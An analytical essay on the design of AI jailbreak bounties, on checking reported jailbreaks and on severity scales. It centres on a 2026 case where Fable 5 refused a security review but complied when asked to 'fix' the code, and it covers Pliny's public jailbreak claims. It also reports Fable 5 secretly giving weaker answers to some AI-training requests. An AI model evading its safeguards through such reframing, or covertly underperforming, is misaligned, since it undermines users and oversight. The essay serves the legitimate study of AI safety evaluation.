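Both companies keep their test questions secret. Publishing them would show attackers which steps the companies consider dangerous. It would also make it easy to tune a classifier until it blocked those questions and little else.

Anthropic shares the questions with every participant it accepts. This weakens the evidence, because someone who knows the questions can adjust a technique until it works on those in particular. A company can guard against this by holding some questions back. For example, participants could develop a technique on five questions, and the grader could then run it on ten they have never seen. If the technique passes the first set and fails the second, it is probably narrower than it looked.

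If the company's engineers train the next classifier on the bounty questions, later participants will find those questions hard even if the model is as vulnerable as before on other questions in the field. The team that builds the classifiers should therefore not have access to the bounty questions, and the bounty team should replace any that end up in the training data.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from judging the test. If the questions came from a first-year textbook, a successful jailbreak would be almost no evidence of risk. The company could let an outside body with the right expertise, such as UK AISI, read the questions and vouch for them without publishing them.

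### What counts as a win

In 2024, Anthropic called a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". OpenAI set the number at ten in 2025 and five in April 2026. By the same calculation as for the attacker who needs 20 correct answers, a technique that works on each question 80% of the time gets all five answered in one attempt 33% of the time, and all ten only 11% of the time. OpenAI's public bounty requires a hijack of an agent to work at least half the time. A jailbreak that worked half the time on each question would get all five answered about 3% of the time.

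Passing the shorter test is also weaker evidence that a jailbreak is universal. If a jailbreak clears every question on the first attempt, and the questions are a fair sample of the field, a ten-question test rules out a success rate below about 74% at the 95% confidence level. A five-question test rules out only rates below about 55%, so the jailbreak might still fail on nearly half the field, which would fall well short of the "vast majority" of queries in Sharma and colleagues' definition.

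In practice, people try more than once, and OpenAI's announcements set no limit on attempts. The technique that works 80% of the time needs about three attempts on average to clear five questions, and about nine to clear ten. So a win shows that a technique can work, but not how reliably. To measure reliability, the grader can run the winning prompt on every question in, say, 20 fresh chats and record how often it succeeds.

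OpenAI has also changed how its bounties treat jailbreaks that trigger moderation. For ChatGPT agent, the prompt only had to get the questions answered from a clean chat, with no earlier conversation. From GPT-5 on, it also had to do so "without prompting moderation". A jailbreak that produced all ten answers but triggered moderation would have won in July 2025 but not in September. The stricter rule is closer to what a criminal needs, since he wants to keep his account. But it leaves out cases where the model gave the answers and only moderation worked. A company should record these separately, because a flag raised after the tenth answer comes too late. The announcements don't specify whether a flag in a later review of the logs counts, or only an immediate block.

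In both 2025 rounds, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer every question, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. A single prompt is more dangerous in one respect, because anyone can copy and paste it, but the difference between one prompt and four matters little to a determined attacker with one target. The second prize was therefore a useful way to gather evidence of danger, but the GPT-5.5 terms no longer mention it.

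A test can also have levels. Anthropic's challenge of 3 to 10 February 2025 had eight, with a question at each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. If the organisers record the level each person reached, they can distinguish a round where everyone failed at the first question from one where several people reached the last.

### Who grades the answers

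A subject expert has to read the answers, because a long, confident answer may still be useless in a laboratory. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to measure how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays on a sliding scale at its own discretion. OpenAI requires a prompt to "successfully answer" the questions but doesn't explain in its rules how graders decide whether it has.

This gives the companies a conflict of interest. A pass costs the company money and adds an awkward finding about its own model, and the company avoids both in the short run by giving a fail. Both companies may still grade fairly, but outsiders can't check. The companies could improve the process at little expense by having two experts mark each answer separately and calling in an outsider when they disagree.

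The graders also need a baseline, and the same model's answers without safeguards would be a sensible one. If a jailbroken answer contains only half as much correct detail as the baseline, the safeguards have still made the attacker's work harder. The company should keep these scores for every submission, including those that earn no bounty. Otherwise, a technique that got answers to four questions out of five looks the same in the records as one that got none.

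### Paying for the first jailbreak or for each one

In its 2025 rounds and for GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak. A team that later found a different technique could receive a discretionary award at best, so it might save the technique for the next round, when it could win the full prize against a new model. OpenAI would then block the first technique while the second still worked, and its records would include only one universal jailbreak no matter how many the model had.

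The rule also discourages some people from starting. If 20 equally good teams compete for $25,000 and one is certain to win, each team's expected winnings are $1,250. At 100 hours of work per team, this comes to $12.50 an hour.

A single prize, though, limits the company's cost and gives researchers a reason to report quickly, because anyone who waits may lose to a faster team. One jailbreak is enough if the company only wants to know whether a universal jailbreak exists. A single prize is a bad choice if the company also wants to know how many there are, or whether fixing the first one helped against the others.

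Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so a second team still has a reason to report, but someone has to decide whether two techniques are different. In its software bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a bug, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. The underlying cause of a jailbreak, however, is often unclear. One practical test is to block the first technique and see whether the second still works. If it does, it deserves its own reward. A small payment for duplicate reports would also be worth the money, because they show how easily other people find the same technique.

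OpenAI's July 2026 announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer specifies the first one. The company may therefore pay for several, though the wording is unclear. Smaller awards for partial wins remain at OpenAI's discretion. Someone whose jailbreak gets the model to answer four questions out of five can't know whether a report will earn $5,000 or nothing, and so may not bother to write one. Publishing the award for each number of questions answered would bring in more reports of these near misses, which are useful early warnings.

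Raising the prize can delay reports, because some researchers will wait if they come to expect increases. OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 while the round was still running, so a team that had waited until July could have earned twice as much as one that reported in June. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate bounty for software vulnerabilities and dealt with this problem by promising to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A jailbreak bounty could have the same rule.

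The new rewards may also draw people away from jailbreaks. Reporting an exceptional software flaw can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, more than three times the top prize for a universal jailbreak. Anyone skilled enough to look for both has a reason to look for software flaws first. If jailbreak reports fall after November, OpenAI shouldn't assume that its safeguards have improved.

### Who may enter

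Most of these programmes admit only people the company has approved. In 2025, OpenAI asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and it also invited people from a list of trusted biology red teamers. For the standing programme, it asks for name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic says it uses invitations because limiting the group lets staff respond to submissions in good time. Knowing who the participants are also matters for security, because a winner ends up with a working universal jailbreak and a set of dangerous answers.

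Screening applicants by credentials has a drawback, because credentials are a poor guide to who is good at jailbreaking. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer in the original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. A form that asked about affiliation and experience might have turned that person away from the contest, which was run by Gray Swan, a firm that tests models for the big developers. If a company admits 50 specialists and none of them wins, it learns something about what specialists can do, but less about what thousands of amateurs could have done by trying other things.

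Gray Swan runs both public and private contests. Its public contest, relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection, is open to beginners and uses only models with their safeguards on. Its private contests, run for AI developers, sometimes use models without safeguards, and the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. People who do well in public can be invited to do real testing work. A jailbreak bounty could recruit in the same way, using an open contest on harmless questions to select people by skill for a private one. This would keep the dangerous questions within a known group.

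But open entry doesn't guarantee many participants. Kahn quotes Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that the pool of capable and willing people has shrunk because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 people engaged.

### What participants may publish

Participants in Anthropic's standing programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal the questions, the models they tested, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

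There is a strong case for keeping the technique secret. Anthropic wants to find and fix major jailbreaks before criminals can use them, and publishing a prompt would make it available to everyone at once. There is also reason to keep the details secret for longer than those of a software bug, because a jailbreak that has been fixed may work again when reworded.

Secrecy doesn't stop someone else from finding the same technique. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic's deadline for disclosing serious software bugs will fall to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that others will discover the same flaw. People can rediscover jailbreaks too, yet the jailbreak agreement has no comparable published deadline. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique the lowest score for discoverability if a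 trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That score is reasonable on the day of the report but less so a year later, when someone else may have found the technique.

The agreements also keep the result from the public, which the argument about criminals doesn't justify nearly as well. A criminal gains little from learning that somebody answered all five questions in June, but customers and regulators would learn a lot from it. Under Anthropic's terms, the company may publish data from the programme, while participants need its permission. If it publishes selectively, nobody else can supply what it left out.

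Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody wins half of all rounds, and that a company announces 90% of the rounds nobody won but only 30% of the rounds somebody did. Three quarters of its announcements will then report that the safeguards held. And when the company stays silent after a round, the chance that somebody won it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 87.5\%$$

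A reader who knew these habits could draw the right conclusion from silence, but hardly anyone outside the company does.

A company can publish the results of a bounty round without revealing the jailbreaks. Before the round starts, it could promise to publish the model and version, the number of participants, the hours they worked, the number of questions and the best score, whatever the outcome. It would keep the prompts and answers secret. Promising in advance matters because it is tempting to find reasons to delay publishing a bad result.

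The terms keep away researchers who want to publish, and may also stop a participant from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. In its software bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

### Legal protection for researchers

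Bounty participants have permission to attack the model, but anyone else who tests its safeguards usually breaks the company's rules and may lose their account or face legal action. Some people will therefore stop looking, and others will post what they find anonymously instead of reporting it. If only approved people can test without risk, the company also decides who gets to examine its model.

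Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise in its software bounty. Researchers must avoid causing harm, stay within the law, and not make threats or demand payment as a condition of reporting. Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith. Because the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, someone who emails one to the company can't be sure that the promise covers them. The promise also doesn't rule out Anthropic closing their account, and it can't bind a prosecutor or another company.

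Under a broader promise, a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and his traffic might look just like a researcher's. The company could reduce this risk by protecting only people who register before they start, use a separate account for testing, and report what they find within a few days. Registration would be much lighter than the vetting for a bounty, since registrants wouldn't receive the secret questions.

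One of the usual bounty conditions fits universal jailbreaks badly. Under Anthropic's software rules, researchers may not exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove it exists. For a universal jailbreak that minimum is large, because proving that a technique works across a whole field requires obtaining many answers that the safeguards should have blocked. A company could solve much of this problem by inventing a forbidden topic and setting its classifiers to block harmless questions about it as if they were dangerous. Researchers could then show that a technique works broadly without producing anything harmful. The technique might still fail on questions that are actually dangerous, so the company would have to test it on those itself.

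## Checking and repairing a reported jailbreak

When a report arrives, the company knows only that somebody believes he has found a jailbreak. Staff have to find out whether the technique works, what it gives an attacker that he couldn't get elsewhere, and whether a repair is worth the trouble it causes honest users. They may have little time. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models three days after their release, while the company was still arguing that the reported jailbreak was minor.

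### From the report to disclosure

In an urgent case, a company will run several of these steps at once, but each depends partly on the ones before it.

1. Reproduce the result. Staff run the reported prompts on the same model version, in the same product and with the same settings.
2. Repeat it. They run the prompts many times and record how often the harmful answer appears.
3. Extend it. They try the technique on other requests in the same field, then in other fields.
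4. Compare it. They give the same task to weaker, widely available models without a jailbreak.
5. Search stored traffic for earlier use of the technique.
6. Repair the safeguards, usually by retraining a classifier.
7. Retest with the original prompts, with reworded ones, and with people who try to get around the repair.
8. Measure how many harmless requests the new safeguards block.
9. Disclose the outcome to the reporter and, without the prompts, to the public.

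Before staff count a reported jailbreak as a success, they have to check which model produced the answer. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a fluent answer about hacking may have come from Opus. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering. Anthropic can find out from its own logs.

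Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 12 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. That is precise enough to tell a dependable technique from a fluke, and the company can compare the estimate with the results after the repair.

The third step is to determine whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal, and staff should do this before they change anything. Once a new classifier blocks the original wording, nobody can test how broadly the technique would have worked unless the company has kept a working copy of the old safeguards.

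Comparison with weaker models is the easiest step to get wrong. The weaker model needs the same input and the same number of attempts, and the graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Staff who already know where a vulnerability is must not hint at it. The tasks also have to be hard enough to reveal a difference, because two models that both find an easy bug may still differ enormously on a hard one.

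A company can search only the past traffic it has kept, and the search works best when the jailbreak looks unusual. Searching for a jailbreak made of odd symbols will return a few matches that analysts can read in full, but searching for one worded as an ordinary request will mostly return messages from innocent customers.

The repair involves a similar trade-off. A classifier trained to block only one wording will miss the next one. Training it to block the whole behaviour instead will also stop people who had good reasons to ask.

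### How the government came to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong classifiers, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations for defensive work. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5.

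Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of these safeguards. Katie Moussouris read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the security firm she runs. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to do a security review but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

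*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models also worried him. It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5, but Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

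Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours in talks early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

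The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone by 10 p.m. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

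Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In return, Anthropic made commitments that included looking for security risks itself and reporting malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

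### What Anthropic tested

On the evening of the order, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as few, minor and previously known, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By the end of June, it had found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

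This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the examples were easy. Some of the vulnerabilities were public knowledge, so they may have been in a model's training data. A more important test would apply the same request to code whose flaws Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 found those flaws, the technique would have given access to the abilities Anthropic meant to restrict. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither of its two posts on the suspension reports a test of this kind.

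The posts also don't give a success rate for the original technique or the results of any search for earlier use. Such a search would have been unusually complete, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic keeps its customer data for 30 days. It would also have been useful because, according to a Semafor report cited by Financial Express, the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, though its evidence was unclear. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it and that it prohibits use from within China. Even a complete search might not have settled the matter, because programmers constantly ask chatbots to fix code and a spy making the same request would be hard to distinguish from them.

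### Who says what about the jailbreak

Most of what the public knows about the government's view comes from unnamed officials, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has spoken publicly. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments, and that no review by other agencies had taken place or was necessary.

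An unnamed official made a much stronger claim in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another described CAISI's tests in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a third view, from a 9 June post by Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at UK AISI.

| Party | Position | Where it comes from |
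|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The technique reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin | Its own posts |
| Commerce Department | Its own evaluation of the risks justified the order | Kessler's testimony |
| Unnamed administration official | Amazon and five other companies opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model | Fox Business |
| CAISI | The old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's summary |
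| CAISI and the National Security Agency | Anthropic's first changes weren't good enough | Unnamed official in Axios |
| Amazon | It doesn't share details of its talks with governments | Spokesperson |
| UK AISI | It made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 | Davies' post |
| Katie Moussouris | The request was ordinary defensive work and no bypass at all | Her own post |

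Both versions of CAISI's view are second-hand, and each favors the party that reported it. They could both be true, since safeguards can be very strong and still fail to stop the disputed technique. A short public statement from CAISI with its test results would be better evidence than either version.

Moussouris is a serious witness because she has decades of experience with software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But she read the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the security professionals who defended Anthropic in an open letter hadn't. Nearly 150 had signed the letter by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They know well what other models can do, but their signatures add little evidence about what Amazon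 found.

Davies' post is the best public evidence on the government's side, although nobody has shown that it influenced the order. His team at AISI got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, its jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a task in which the model uses tools. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement three days later that nobody had disclosed a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. AISI may have attacked an earlier version of the safeguards, or AISI and Anthropic may have disagreed about what counts as harmful.

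### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawal

Anthropic's main argument was that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, nobody could release a new model. The company had found such jailbreaks before the launch. SC Media's summary of the technical report on Fable 5 describes a public bounty in which about 100,000 attempts produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. Withdrawing the model would take the ability away from defenders who follow the rules, but not from attackers if, as the open letter argued, they could turn to GPT-5.5 or Kimi.

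The officials' case begins with the fact that Fable 5's safeguards are all that separates the public from a model that Anthropic itself considers too dangerous for general release. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had bypassed those safeguards but didn't know how broadly the method worked. An attack on a bank can't be undone, unlike taking a model offline for three weeks. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, also points out a weakness in the argument that the request was purely defensive. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker can use the same request to learn where the vulnerability is.

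The decision should depend on how much more harm attackers could do with Fable 5 than with the models they would use instead. If Opus 4.8 helps them just as much, the extra harm is close to zero, however frightening the output looks. The comparison with weaker models therefore deserves more weight than whether the request counts as a jailbreak. So far, that comparison favours Anthropic. Evidence that the technique also uncovers flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find would reverse this. Such evidence may exist if the claim about the five other companies is correct, but nobody has published it.

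The jailbreak makes the order's scope harder to justify than the order itself. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak because they already had access to abilities that Fable 5 blocks. Jassy had expressed concern about all leading models, yet the order restricted only Anthropic's.

In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accuse Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of not taking the problem seriously. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic's growing list of Mythos customers had damaged trust. On the public evidence, the jailbreak alone was too weak a reason for a three-week withdrawal,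 though a pause of a few days to run the harder comparison would have been reasonable. Anyone who judges the jailbreak's severity by the suspension will probably overestimate it.

### What the repair achieved

The new classifier's block rate is over 99% by Anthropic's own count. The official who spoke to Axios said the repair took more than one round because the government's testers rejected the first changes.

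To support a figure of 99% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. It also doesn't give the technique's success rate before the repair, which is needed to measure the improvement. If the technique now works 1% of the time, the classifier has made it 40 times less reliable if it used to work 40% of the time, but only five times less reliable if it used to work 5% of the time.

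An attacker can also retry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring should detect that many retries, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Both points make the remaining 1% less worrying, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement about the content of those answers.

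Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is strange because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So an attacker may lose very little on the examples in Amazon's report, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop him. The repair mainly makes sense as protection against harder cases, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8. If the technique could never have worked in those cases, as Anthropic's account suggests, the new classifier adds little safety to justify its drawbacks.

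Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which looks too strong if a 99% block counts as a fix. She also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. That seems to have happened, because Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The cost in false alarms

Fable 5 was already very cautious. Anthropic said in its launch post (archived) that the safeguards were stricter than would be ideal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said its filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

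Before the repair, the reported rate at which Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 varied with the unit and the task. Anthropic put it at fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw 2% on a set of office-type tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. An average over all users can therefore hide a group for whom the model barely works.

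The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted by request or by session. If a coding session has 50 requests, a false alarm on one request in a thousand interrupts about 5% of sessions. A company could truthfully publish either rate, although the rate per session is about 50 times higher.

Anthropic hasn't said how much the new classifier increased the number of harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. Even a small increase could affect many people. As a hypothetical example, if users sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an additional 0.5% of them, it would block 50,000 more. If attackers used the technique 100 times a day and the classifier caught 99 of those attempts, it would block about 500 harmless requests for every harmful one. That might be justified if each harmful request could lead to a serious attack, but not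 if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

To measure how many more legitimate requests the new classifier blocks, a company can run it and the old one on the same sample of ordinary traffic and have people check the requests that the two classify differently. It should report results for security professionals separately, since their work looks most like an attack and they would have little effect on an overall average. Moussouris titled her post of 2 July "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

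Users can help find false alarms only if they know that their requests have been blocked. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about training AI models and didn't tell users. After a backlash, Anthropic began sending those requests to Opus 4.8 instead and telling users when it did so. It promised to notify users in the same way when the new cyber classifier blocks a request.

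A company can later restore some of the harmless work that an emergency repair blocked. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier, it rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research content while allowing more harmless work. This took several weeks. An emergency repair can't take that long, so a company should plan a second, slower revision as soon as it has released the first.

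### Pliny's claims against Fable 5

Amazon's researchers wrote a report that Anthropic could check. Most people who announce a jailbreak publicly give much less to check. Within 48 hours of Fable 5's release, a well-known anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator said on X that he had "liberated" it. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) describes the kinds of techniques he named, but its account relies on his own post. Anthropic denied his claim, and at the end of June it still classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

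Pliny has a long record of getting past the safeguards of several companies' models and has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its own, so Anthropic had reason to take him seriously. But his claim needs the same checks as Amazon's, because a screenshot can't establish that Fable 5 rather than Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, that the answers were correct, or that weaker models couldn't have written them.

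In July Pliny claimed to have a technique that works on all leading models, but he withheld it. This keeps it away from criminals but leaves outsiders with nothing to reproduce. The companies may be able to find the technique without his help, because testing a jailbreak on a hosted model sends the prompts to the developer's servers. To do so, a company would have to identify the account he used and still have the logs. Pliny could also prove his claim without publishing the technique, by running it on questions that an independent body such as AISI chooses at the time of the test.

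According to Infobae, which cites Time magazine, Pliny began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. A company that answers reports quickly and explains its verdict may therefore have fewer public claims to investigate.

### When the company can't reproduce a claim

A company may fail to reproduce a reported jailbreak because the claim is false, the report is incomplete, or a classifier has changed since the report was made. The more likely the company would have been to reproduce a genuine jailbreak, the more strongly its failure suggests that the claim is false.

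Say that staff think a claim has a 30% chance of being true. With the full prompts and the right model version, they would reproduce a real jailbreak 70% of the time. If they fail, the chance that the claim is true falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 11\%$$

If a report contains only a screenshot and a vague description, a company's testers might reproduce a real jailbreak 10% of the time. If the company initially thought there was a 30% chance that the jailbreak was real, a failed attempt would lower that only to about 28%. The company would have learned almost nothing, and saying publicly that it "could not reproduce" the jailbreak would make its safeguards sound better tested than they are.

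If the company can't reproduce a reported jailbreak, it should record the claim as unconfirmed and note the model version, the number of attempts and what information was missing. It should ask the reporter for that information and try again when it arrives or when a similar report comes in. It can call the claim false only if it has evidence against it, for example if the logs show that another model wrote the answer or an expert finds that the supposedly dangerous instructions don't work.

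## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Once a company has confirmed a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to fix it and how to record it alongside others. A simple count gives every jailbreak equal weight. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that this wasn't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe.

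Shah's objection is fair about the size of the counts. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining about 60 public techniques, so many of the 448 attacks probably share most of their parts, and some may give an attacker little of value. Severity ratings could therefore change how Gemini compares with Grok, but they could hardly close the gap between Gemini and the two models where the same search found nothing.

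Companies and governments also need a common scale for discussing how serious a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the suspension of Fable 5 had shown that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

### What software scoring offers

Software security has had a severity scale for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a number from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how much access the attacker needs beforehand, and how badly an attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected system. The damage criteria suit jailbreaks poorly. When a model writes ransomware for a stranger, the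 developer's own system keeps running and leaks nothing, so someone who applied CVSS literally might give the jailbreak a 0. The score also doesn't depend on whether the attacker could have got the same result from another tool, which is the most important thing to know about a jailbreak.

Even for software, a severity score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a critique of Anthropic's plan, cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. Security teams now combine the score with other evidence, such as a forecast of whether attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data on which techniques attackers use, and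 most of that data is in developers' private logs.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the good parts.
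- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. In the June wording that Resilient Cyber quotes, a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

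Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could help even the best hackers but be so fiddly that only an expert prompter can make it work.

The rater starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad or famous the technique is. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level. The rater can then raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. The first example covers cases where a narrow jailbreak does more harm than a broad one.

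Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it, so adding up level numbers can mislead. Suppose one company has ten jailbreaks at CJS-1 and another has one at CJS-4. Adding the level numbers gives 10 to 4, which makes the first company look worse. Weighted by seriousness, the comparison is 10 to 64 if each level is four times as serious as the last, but 10 to 8 if it is only twice as serious. Since Anthropic doesn't specify the factor, a company should publish the number of jailbreaks at each level rather than a total or an average.

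### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2026, it released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum calls this an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and is taking comments until 21 December. The table combines her account with Ferreira's (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

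| | Anthropic's draft (July) | The Forum's version 1.0 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak gives an attacker | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How soon it could become a problem | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
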